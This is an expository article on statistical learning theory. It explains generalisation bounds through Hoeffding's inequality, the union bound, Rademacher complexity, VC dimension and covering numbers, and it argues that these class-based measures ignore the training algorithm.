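# Complexity measures for generalisation (Rademacher complexity, covering numbers, fractal dimension) and why they ignore the optimisation algorithm

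## Training error, test error and the worst case over a set of models

Generalisation is a model's ability to make accurate predictions on examples it did not see in training. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The classical bounds come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from random samples. They depend on the size of the set of models that training could have chosen from, because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad model that fits the training data by luck.

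Theorists measure the size of a set of models in several ways. They can count the models, or use Rademacher complexity (how well models in the set can match random plus and minus signs), covering numbers (how many small balls it takes to cover the set) or fractal dimension (how fast that number grows as the balls shrink). If the set is fixed beforehand, none of these measures depends on the procedure that searches it. Yet engineers put much of their effort into that procedure, choosing which optimiser to run, how large its steps should be and when to stop it.

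### The learning problem

A sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ consists of $n$ training examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution $D$. Each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". A model is a rule that turns inputs into predictions, and it is specified by a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers called weights. The loss $\ell(w, z)$ scores the model's prediction on a single example $z$. For classification, the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

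The population risk is the average loss on a fresh example from $D$, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the sample:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(w, z)], \qquad \hat R_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i).$$

Practitioners call the empirical risk the training error. They can't compute the population risk because they don't know $D$, so they estimate it by the test error, the average loss on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap of a model is $R(w) - \hat R_S(w)$. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, note that the population risk is the empirical risk plus this gap. Once training has pushed the empirical risk close to zero, the population risk is therefore almost equal to the gap.

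The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of models a learning algorithm can choose from. For a neural network, it is usually every possible setting of the weights in one architecture. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a model in $H$ with the lowest empirical risk, regardless of how it was found.

### How training picks a model

Neural networks are too complicated for anyone to write down an ERM directly, so engineers search for one step by step. Gradient descent (GD) starts from some initial weights $w_0$, usually random, and moves repeatedly against the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest:

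$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla \hat R_S(w_t).$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. The zero-one loss is no use here, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training therefore runs on a smoother substitute such as cross-entropy. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes each step cheaper by averaging over a small random batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples in place of all $n$:

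$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z_i).$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, and the run ends after $T$ steps. An epoch, which is one pass through the data, takes $n/b$ steps. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, that is 500 steps.

These settings affect which model training produces, as well as how quickly. Hardt and Recht analyse a quadratic loss, which covers linear regression and for which GD has an exact formula. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01 along a steep direction and 0.001 along a flat one. After 100 steps, 37 per cent of the distance remains along the steep direction and 90 per cent along the flat one. After 1,000 steps, the steep direction has almost converged, while 37 per cent remains along the flat one.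 Along directions with zero curvature the weights never move, so their final position there depends only on the starting point.

Engineers often use the data to choose $T$. In early stopping, they hold out a validation set, measure the model on it during training, and halt when the score stops improving. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes the common "patience" version, which ends the run after a set number of epochs without improvement and keeps the best saved copy of the weights. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) uses a typical setup: 15 per cent of the training data for validation, a patience of five, a limit of 150 epochs, which training rarely reached, and a return to the weights with the lowest validation loss.

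Apicella and colleagues trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets. No validation criterion did best in every case, and the ranking of the criteria changed substantially when the researchers also used the criterion to decide when to stop training.

A learning algorithm is a map $A$ that takes the sample $S$ and a random seed $s$, which sets the initial weights and the batch order, and returns a model $\hat w = A(S, s)$. The step size $\eta$, the batch size and the stopping rule are part of $A$, so changing $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 gives a different map into the same class $H$.

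### A model fixed in advance, and a model chosen with the data

Suppose somebody writes down the weights $w$ before seeing any data. The losses $\ell(w, z_1), \dots, \ell(w, z_n)$ are then independent random numbers whose mean is exactly $R(w)$, and the question is only how far an average of such numbers can stray from its mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the answer for numbers between 0 and 1:

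$$P\big(R(w) - \hat R_S(w) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(w) \le \hat R_S(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the square root is 0.0055, about half a percentage point. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so the guarantee is the same for a model with a billion weights as for a model with ten.

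This formula does not apply to the trained model $\hat w$. Wu (2025), in *Generalization via Uniform Concentration*, explains that $\hat w$ depends on every training example, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent, and its gap can be arbitrarily large. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis by Vaishnavh Nagarajan, describes the problem using bad samples, which are the samples on which a given model's training error is badly misleading. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that each model's bad samples are rare, but it does not identify them, and they differ from model to model. Training selects a model that does well on the sample, so it is prone to select one for which that sample is bad.

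*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives an example of this failure. A university has $2n$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The set of models contains every possible assignment of "even" or "odd" to ID numbers. A learner that sees $n$ randomly chosen students can memorise their answers and reach zero training error. But it can only guess for the students it hasn't seen, who make up at least half of the total, so its population risk is at least 1/4. With 50,000 examples, the careless use of Hoeffding's inequality would have put that risk at 0.0055 or less.

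People still compute the formula for trained models. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses it as a rule for comparing classifiers. The paper warns that the rule gives no guarantee when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate the classifier, and it tests experimentally how often the rule holds.

Fresh data avoids the difficulty. Examples not used in training are independent of $\hat w$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and 10,000 such examples are enough to estimate the population risk to within 0.012 at $\delta = 0.05$. The Princeton lecture notes *Basics of generalization theory* concede that an experimenter who wants to know the gap does not need theory. Nagarajan objects that a held-out score does not explain why the model did well on unseen data. Theorists want that explanation, so they look for a bound that uses only the training sample.

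### The worst-case gap over a finite class

The classical repair is to stop asking about $\hat w$ in particular. Whatever model the algorithm returns, it belongs to $H$, so its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in the class:

$$R(\hat w) - \hat R_S(\hat w) \;\le\; \sup_{w \in H} \big( R(w) - \hat R_S(w) \big).$$

The right-hand side is the worst-case gap. The trained model does not appear in it, so we no longer have to handle the dependence between the model and the sample. Uniform convergence means that this gap shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

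For a class with finitely many models the proof takes three lines. By Hoeffding's inequality, each fixed $w$ in $H$ has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any model in $H$ has so large a gap is at most $|H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $w$ in $H$ at once,

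$$R(w) - \hat R_S(w) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The only new term is $\ln|H|$, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the penalty for searching the class. It adds little when the class is small. With 50,000 examples, going from one model to a thousand raises the bound from 0.0055 to 0.0099. The algorithm does not appear in the formula because the guarantee already covers every model it could have returned.

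The theorem also explains why it makes sense to minimise training error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that if every model's empirical risk is within $\varepsilon$ of its population risk, then the ERM's population risk is within $2\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class. This is because the ERM's population risk is at most $\varepsilon$ above its empirical risk, which is no higher than the best model's empirical risk. The best model's empirical risk is in turn at most $\varepsilon$ above its population risk.

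The finite-class bound works well for early stopping. The checkpoints of a run depend on the training examples and the seed, and the validation set is used only to select among them, so they form a finite class that is fixed independently of the validation set. Choosing among 150 checkpoints by their error on 5,000 validation examples gives a bound of 0.028, against 0.017 for a single checkpoint fixed beforehand. This difference is why *path_boost* (2026), which describes a software package with built-in early stopping, tells users to report accuracy on a separate test set and to treat the validation score as optimistic.

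### Counting the weights of a network

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a neural network's class is finite on a computer, although its weights are real-valued in theory. If each weight uses 32 bits, a network with $d$ weights has at most $2^{32d}$ settings, so $\ln|H|$ is at most $32\,d \ln 2$, or about $22.2\,d$. For 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is as follows.

| Number of weights | Logarithm of the class size | Bound on the gap |
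|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,200 | 0.47 |
| 4,500 | 99,800 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 22.2 million | 14.9 |
| 1,649,402 | 36.6 million | 19.1 |

For a loss between 0 and 1 the gap can never exceed 1, so from roughly 4,500 weights upwards the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. The last row is for a real image classifier, a version of the Inception architecture for which Hardt and Recht report results. After training on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it classified all of them correctly, along with between 85.75 and 89.31 per cent of the test images, depending on which safeguards against overfitting were used. The measured gap was therefore between 0.11 and 0.14, and the bound is more than a hundred times larger.

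Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 halves the bound, and even one-bit weights would leave it at 3.4, which is still too large to be useful. With 32-bit weights, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion training images. Wu concludes that the number of parameters is a good guide only for underparameterised models, those with fewer weights than examples.

Part of the looseness comes from the union bound, which adds the failure probabilities of all the models as though no two ever failed on the same sample. Two networks whose weights differ only in the last decimal place make nearly the same predictions, so they fail together. Rademacher complexity and covering numbers account for that overlap. The rest of the looseness comes from the class itself, which includes every network that memorises its training images and misclassifies new ones, whether or not SGD would ever reach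 it.

### What the later bounds take over

The proof assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that new examples come from the same distribution. The more refined bounds keep these assumptions, so they don't cover cases like Seldin's example of a language model that is trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically.

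Hoeffding's inequality also requires the loss to be bounded, and a loss that ranges from $a$ to $b$ multiplies the bound by $b - a$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so theorists usually state their results for the zero-one loss or a clipped substitute, even when the model was trained on cross-entropy.

Finally, the theorem requires the class $H$ to be fixed before the data arrive. Otherwise, one could train a network, declare afterwards that $H$ contained only that network, put $|H| = 1$ into the formula and get 0.0055 again. Seldin's memorising learner could get the same value this way and still be wrong about a quarter of the students. Any method of shrinking the class to the models an optimiser really reaches must not amount to this trick.

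## Rademacher complexity: how well a class can fit random signs

Rademacher complexity avoids the waste in the union bound because it depends only on the models' outputs on the sample. Roughly, it measures how well the best model in the class matches a list of random plus and minus signs, averaged over such lists. Random signs contain no pattern, so a class that can match them can also match the chance features of a particular training sample.

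Probabilists had used random signs in proofs since the early 1980s. *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2001) proposed computing Rademacher complexity from the training data and using it to penalise large classes. *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002) applied it to neural networks and to classifiers that combine many simple rules by voting. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proved general risk bounds and worked out most of the rules people now use to calculate it.

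### Definition and a calculation by hand

Let $F$ be a set of functions that each assign a number to an example. $F$ may contain the models themselves or, as in the main theorem below, their losses. For each of the $n$ examples, toss a fair coin and record $\sigma_i = +1$ or $\sigma_i = -1$. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $F$ on the sample $S$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\,\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(z_i)\right].$$

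The sum is large when $f$ is positive where the sign is plus and negative where it is minus. The supremum over $F$ measures how well the class can match one list of signs, and the expectation averages this over all lists while the sample stays fixed. Averaging over samples as well gives the expected Rademacher complexity, $\mathrm{Rad}_n(F) = \mathbb{E}_S[\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(F)]$.

With two examples, there are four equally likely lists of signs. The table gives the best score on each list for three classes of functions that output $+1$ or $-1$: one that contains only the constant function $+1$, one that contains both constants, and one that contains a function for every possible pair of outputs.

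| Signs | Only the constant $+1$ | Both constants | All four output pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+\,+$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $+\,-$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $-\,+$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $-\,-$ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A class with a single function has complexity 0 for every $n$, because each random sign has mean zero. This is consistent with the earlier result that a model fixed in advance needs no allowance for class size. For the class of two constants, Wu shows that the complexity falls like $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.008 at 10,000 examples. A class that can produce every list of outputs has complexity 1 for every $n$.

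Wu concludes that no bound built on Rademacher complexity can shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt n$, because a class of just two constant functions already has a complexity of that size. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) obtain faster rates in *Local Rademacher Complexities* by computing the complexity only over functions with small training error.

For models that output $+1$ or $-1$, the random signs can be treated as labels. A model that matches a share $a$ of them scores $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$, so a complexity of 0.2 means that the best-fitting model gets 60 per cent of the random labels right on average. Koltchinskii shows that computing the complexity amounts to finding the ERM on a randomly relabelled sample. The class in Seldin's birthday example fits any relabelling of distinct students perfectly, so its complexity is 1.

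Definitions differ slightly between authors. Bartlett and Mendelson put an absolute value around the sum and multiply it by $2/n$ instead of $1/n$, which makes their numbers about twice as large. The absolute value makes no difference to a class that contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, but it can matter a little for other classes. Adding the absolute value alone would raise the score of the lone constant $+1$ in the table from 0 to 0.5.

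### Proof of the generalisation bound

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and let $F$ be the set of loss functions $z \mapsto \ell(w,z)$ for all $w$ in the hypothesis class $H$. The theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R(w) - \hat R_S(w) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof bounds the worst-case gap $\Phi(S) = \sup_{w \in H}(R(w) - \hat R_S(w))$. It first shows that $\Phi(S)$ is close to its average over samples with high probability, and then bounds that average.

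For the first part, replace one training example with another. Each model's empirical risk moves by at most $1/n$, so the largest gap also moves by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent inputs with this property. If changing the $i$-th input alone can change the function by at most $c_i$, then the function exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2}$. Here every $c_i$ is $1/n$, so the probability is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, and setting that equal to $\delta$ gives

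$$\Phi(S) \le \mathbb{E}_S[\Phi(S)] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square-root term is the same as in Hoeffding's bound for one model fixed in advance. The size of the class affects only the average $\mathbb{E}_S[\Phi(S)]$.

The average still involves the unknown population risk. To remove it, imagine a second sample $S' = (z'_1, \dots, z'_n)$ from the same distribution, independent of the first. Theorists call it a ghost sample, since it exists only in the proof. The population risk of a fixed $w$ is the average of $\hat R_{S'}(w)$ over all ghost samples, and therefore

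$$\mathbb{E}_S[\Phi(S)] = \mathbb{E}_S \sup_{w}\, \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[\hat R_{S'}(w) - \hat R_S(w)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{S,S'} \sup_{w} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\ell(w,z'_i) - \ell(w,z_i)\big).$$

The inequality holds because the supremum on the right is taken separately for each ghost sample, while on the left the same $w$ applies to all of them.

Now consider the pair $z_i$ and $z'_i$. Both come from the same distribution, independently, so swapping them does not change the expectation. The swap does reverse the sign of the $i$-th term in the sum. Since any set of swaps leaves the expectation unchanged, we can toss a coin for each pair and swap only when it lands on minus. The expectation is then equal to

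$$\mathbb{E}_{S,S',\sigma}\, \sup_{w}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,u_i(w), \qquad\text{where}\quad u_i(w) = \ell(w,z'_i) - \ell(w,z_i).$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the expression is at most the sum of two terms, one with only ghost examples and one with only training examples. Each term equals $\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$, because $-\sigma_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$. Therefore $\mathbb{E}_S[\Phi(S)] \le 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$, which completes the proof.

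Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote a version of this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They separate assumptions that textbooks often combine. Both McDiarmid's inequality and the swap need independent examples, but only the swap needs them to share a distribution. The loss must still be bounded.

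The theorem also needs a technical condition on the class, because the supremum over an uncountable set of models may not be a proper random variable, which would leave the probability in the theorem undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the result for countable classes, then extend it to classes in which a countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every model and the loss varies continuously from model to model. A network with real-valued weights and a continuous loss meets this condition.

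The upper bound, with its factor of 2, is loose by only a limited amount, because Koltchinskii gives a matching inequality in the other direction. If we take absolute values of both the gap and the random sum, the average worst-case gap is at least $\tfrac12 \mathrm{Rad}_n(F) - \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt n}$. With 10,000 examples and a complexity of 0.1, the average worst-case gap lies between 0.045 and 0.2. So when the Rademacher complexity is large, then for a typical sample, some model in the class has a large gap between its training and population risk.

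The complexity in the theorem is still an average over samples from an unknown distribution. But replacing one example changes $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(F)$ by at most $1/n$ too, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality lets us substitute the value measured on the actual sample. Allowing a failure probability of $\delta/2$ for each use gives

$$R(w) - \hat R_S(w) \;\le\; 2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

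### Finite sets and the VC dimension

The definition asks for the best function in the class for every one of $2^n$ lists of signs, which is hopeless to compute directly. In practice, theorists bound it with a few general results. Massart's lemma covers finite sets: if $F$ has $|F|$ members and their outputs lie between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(F) \le M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|F|}{n}}.$$

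The proof resembles the union bound. Let $Z_f = \sum_i \sigma_i f(z_i)$ and take any $\lambda > 0$. The exponential function is convex, so

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_f Z_f]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_f Z_f}\big] \le \sum_{f \in F}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z_f}\big] \le |F|\,e^{n\lambda^2M^2/2}.$$

The last step holds because the average of $e^{\lambda f(z_i)}$ and $e^{-\lambda f(z_i)}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 f(z_i)^2/2}$. Taking logarithms, minimising the bound over $\lambda$ and dividing by $n$ gives the lemma.

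For a small finite class, the lemma does not improve on the union bound. Shifting a loss between 0 and 1 to centre it on zero leaves the complexity unchanged, and the lemma then leads to a term of $\sqrt{2\ln|H|/n}$ in the bound on the gap, twice the corresponding term from the union bound. The lemma becomes useful because $|F|$ need only count functions that differ on the sample. An infinite class of classifiers with outputs $+1$ and $-1$ can produce at most $2^n$ different lists of outputs on $n$ examples, and it often produces far fewer.

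The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number $v$ for which the class can produce all $2^v$ lists of $+1$ and $-1$ outputs on some set of $v$ inputs. For example, consider the class of classifiers that output $+1$ for numbers above some threshold and $-1$ for numbers below it. They can give a single number either output, but they can never give $+1$ to the smaller of two numbers and $-1$ to the larger, so the class has VC dimension 1. On $n$ different numbers they produce only $n+1$ lists, although there are infinitely many thresholds.

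Sauer's lemma generalises this count. A class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most $\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{n}{i}$ lists on $n$ inputs, and this sum is at most $(en/v)^v$ when $n \ge v$. If we remove one input, the number of lists on all $n$ inputs equals the number on the remaining $n-1$, plus the number of those shorter lists that the class can extend in both ways. The lists that extend both ways form a class of VC dimension at most $v-1$, because if they included every list on some $v$ inputs, adding the removed input would give $v+1$ inputs on which the original class produces every list. The binomial sum then follows by induction, using the recursion behind Pascal's triangle.

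Massart's lemma then turns the count into a bound on the complexity of the models:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(H) \le \sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(en/v)}{n}}.$$

For the zero-one loss, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is exactly half that of the models, so the factor of 2 in the theorem cancels. With VC dimension $v = 10$ and 10,000 examples, the gap between true and training error is at most $0.126 + 0.015 = 0.141$ at 99 per cent confidence. The bound exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, once $v$ is more than roughly a fifth of the number of examples.

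Bartlett and Mendelson show that the Rademacher bound is never much worse than the classical VC bound and can be considerably better, because it can use the VC dimension of the class on the actual sample. They also use covering numbers to remove the logarithm from the bound. Neither refinement helps when the VC dimension is enormous. Koltchinskii and Panchenko point out that it can be very large or even infinite for neural networks, which rules out using the VC bound directly.

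### Lipschitz losses and margins

A class of real-valued models need not have a small VC dimension to have a small Rademacher complexity. To use this, we have to pass from the models' outputs to their losses. A function $\varphi$ is $L$-Lipschitz if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most $L$ times as much. The contraction lemma states that applying such a function to every output multiplies the complexity by at most $L$:

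$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(\varphi \circ F) \le L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S(F).$$

Wu proves it one sign at a time. Fix all the signs except the last, and let $A(f)$ be the sum of the first $n-1$ terms. The average over the two values of the last sign is

$$\tfrac12 \sup_{f,f'}\big[A(f) + A(f') + \varphi(f(z_n)) - \varphi(f'(z_n))\big] \le \tfrac12 \sup_{f,f'}\big[A(f) + A(f') + L\,|f(z_n) - f'(z_n)|\big].$$

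Exchanging $f$ and $f'$ leaves the right-hand bracket unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value without changing the supremum. This gives the average with $L f(z_n)$ in place of $\varphi(f(z_n))$. Doing the same for every other sign proves the lemma. Each example can have its own $\varphi_i$, so the loss may depend on the label. Bartlett and Mendelson's version, which defines Rademacher complexity with an absolute value, has a factor of $2L$ and requires $\varphi(0) = 0$.

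The zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it is not Lipschitz. Koltchinskii and Panchenko avoid this problem by using the margin, which is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) multiplied by the model's real-valued output. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a large one means that the output is far from the decision boundary. Their substitute loss is 1 when the margin is negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to $\gamma$, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is $1/\gamma$-Lipschitz and never smaller than the zero-one loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the rate of wrong predictions.

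Increasing $\gamma$ makes the complexity term smaller but counts more training examples as partial errors. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's theorem lets an experimenter choose $\gamma$ after seeing the data, as long as the substitute losses to choose from were listed in advance. Using the $k$-th loss on the list adds $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ to the bound, or about 0.02 for the hundredth loss with 10,000 examples.

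### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so that its output on input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. Let the class contain every $w$ of Euclidean length at most $B$, and suppose that every input has length at most $R$ (here a number, not the risk $R(w)$). For a given list of signs,

$$\sup_{\|w\| \le B} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, w\cdot x_i = \sup_{\|w\|\le B} w \cdot \Big(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i x_i\Big) = \frac{B}{n}\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i x_i\Big\|,$$

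because the best $w$ points in the same direction as the signed sum and has the full length $B$. It remains to find the average length of the signed sum. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. When we multiply out the square, each term $\sigma_i\sigma_j\, x_i\cdot x_j$ with $i \neq j$ averages to zero, since the two signs are independent. Only the squared lengths of the inputs survive:

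$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \le \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i\|^2} \le \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $n$ inputs of length $R$ all pointed in the same direction, their sum would have length $nR$. With random signs they mostly cancel, and the sum has length only about $\sqrt n\,R$. The inequality does not involve the number of weights $d$, and Bartlett and Mendelson also prove it for kernel methods, which are linear models in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions.

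With $B = 10$, $R = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the complexity of the models is at most $10 \times 1/100 = 0.1$. For a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, such as the substitute loss above with $\gamma = 1$, the contraction lemma implies that the complexity of the losses is also at most 0.1. The theorem bounds the gap by twice this complexity, 0.2, plus the square-root term, which at 99 per cent confidence is $\sqrt{\ln(100)/20{,}000}$, about 0.015. At that confidence, no model in the class has a gap above 0.215, so a model with a training loss of 0.05 has a population risk of at most 0.265.

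This bound is loose but not vacuous, and it is the same for ten weights as for a million. A bound based on counting the possible settings of a million 32-bit weights would be about 33 at this sample size. The bound here stays below 1 only because the norm limit $B$ is small. With $B = 50$ the first term alone reaches 1, and halving that term at a fixed $B$ takes four times as many examples.

Measuring the length of $w$ differently makes the bound depend on $d$ again, though only weakly. Suppose the absolute values of the weights sum to at most $W$ and no entry of an input exceeds $X$ in absolute value. Sonoda and colleagues verify that the complexity is then at most $XW\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$. The best $w$ under this limit puts all its weight on a single coordinate, with either sign, so Massart's lemma applies to a set of just $2d$ functions. With $X = W = 1$ and 10,000 examples, going from a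 thousand coordinates to a million raises the bound from 0.039 to 0.054. Bounds for neural networks with similar norm limits are harder to prove, because each layer multiplies the outputs of the one before.

### What depends on the data

Rademacher complexity is data-dependent. In the linear calculation, for example, the first bound depends on the lengths of the sampled inputs. If half of the 10,000 inputs have length 1 and the other half have length 0.1, the complexity is at most 0.071 instead of 0.1. The VC dimension, by contrast, is the same for every distribution of inputs.

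This can help with model selection, where an experimenter chooses among several classes by adding a complexity penalty to the training error. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* (2000), cite a comparison by Lozano on one such task, in which each class consists of unions of intervals. Rademacher penalties performed better there than VC penalties or cross-validation, which tests models on held-out parts of the data.

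In principle, one can measure the complexity directly, and Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single sample and a single list of signs are enough. For functions with outputs between $-1$ and 1 and 10,000 examples, the score of the best function on that one list is within 0.033 of the expected complexity with 99 per cent probability. The difficulty is finding that function. Koltchinskii notes that often only an approximate solution is available, with unknown accuracy. A search that misses the best function underestimates the complexity, which could make the resulting bound false.

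In binary classification, the empirical Rademacher complexity of a class depends on the inputs but not on their labels. Under the zero-one loss, each label only multiplies a random sign by $+1$ or $-1$, and the product is still equally likely to be positive or negative. The complexity of a class on a set of photographs is therefore the same whether the labels are correct or shuffled.

Rademacher complexity also does not depend on which model training returned, because the supremum runs over all of $H$. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) observe in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that a guarantee for a whole class can be too restrictive, since a complex class may still contain models that generalise well.

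Koltchinskii and Panchenko, who pioneered the method, tested their margin bounds on AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds a classifier in rounds by adding simple rules to a weighted vote. In their experiments, bounds sharper than their theory could justify still held. They suggested that AdaBoost might return classifiers from only a small part of the set of all possible votes, whereas the theory had measured the whole set. Koltchinskii likewise argued that, for algorithms that work in steps, complexity should be measured on the functions that occur during the run. He proposed computing the Rademacher penalty over a finite pool of functions that the data determine as the run proceeds, instead of over classes chosen in advance.

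## Covering numbers and fractal dimension: counting a set at a chosen resolution

Massart's lemma applies only to finite classes of functions, and the norm argument applies only to linear models. Most classes are neither finite nor linear. To handle them, we choose a resolution $\varepsilon$, treat models closer than $\varepsilon$ as one model, and count how many are left. This count is the covering number, and fractal dimension describes how quickly it grows as the resolution becomes finer.

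### Covers of weights and covers of predictions

An $\varepsilon$-cover of a set $W$, given a way to measure distance between its members, is a finite selection of members such that every member of $W$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a selected one. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-cover. The interval from 0 to 1 has $N(0.01) = 50$, because each selected point covers a stretch of length 0.02. Wu interprets $\log_2 N(\varepsilon)$, the metric entropy, as the number of bits needed to specify a member of the set to precision $\varepsilon$. For the interval at this precision, that is 5.6 bits.

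The distance between two models can be measured in weight space, as the Euclidean length $\|w - w'\|$, or in prediction space, as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs on the $n$ training inputs. These distances can differ sharply. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, can move the weight vector a long way, but it leaves every output unchanged, so the prediction-space distance is zero.

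If moving the weights by some distance changes any output by at most $L$ times that distance, then an $\varepsilon/L$-cover of the weights gives an $\varepsilon$-cover of the predictions. A cover of the predictions need not give a cover of the weights, so the count in weight space can be much larger than the number of points needed to cover the predictions.

Theorists use both kinds of cover for neural networks. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) covers the parameters for networks with smooth activation functions. For piecewise-linear networks, it uses the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions, which bounds the covering number in prediction space for every possible sample. In both cases, $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ grows with the number of weights.

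### The bound at one resolution

Let $W$ be a set of weight vectors fixed before the data arrive. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and $b$ and is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights, so that $|\ell(w,z) - \ell(w',z)| \le L\|w-w'\|$ for every example $z$. Choose a smallest $\varepsilon$-cover of $W$, and fix a list of random signs. Every $w$ in $W$ has some $w'$ in the cover within distance $\varepsilon$, and replacing $w$ by $w'$ changes each loss by at most $L\varepsilon$. Therefore

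$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell(w,z_i) \;\le\; L\varepsilon + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell(w',z_i).$$

The right-hand side is at most $L\varepsilon$ plus the largest signed sum in the cover. That holds for every $w$, so it holds for the supremum over $W$. Averaging over the signs and applying Massart's lemma to the $N(\varepsilon)$ members of the cover gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_S \;\le\; L\varepsilon + b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

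*Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2023) proves the bound this way. The first term comes from rounding and the second from choosing among the rounded models. A finer resolution reduces the first and raises the second. The average worst-case gap is at most twice the complexity. Centring the losses on $b/2$ halves the second term, so the gap is at most $2L\varepsilon + b\sqrt{2\ln N(\varepsilon)/n}$.

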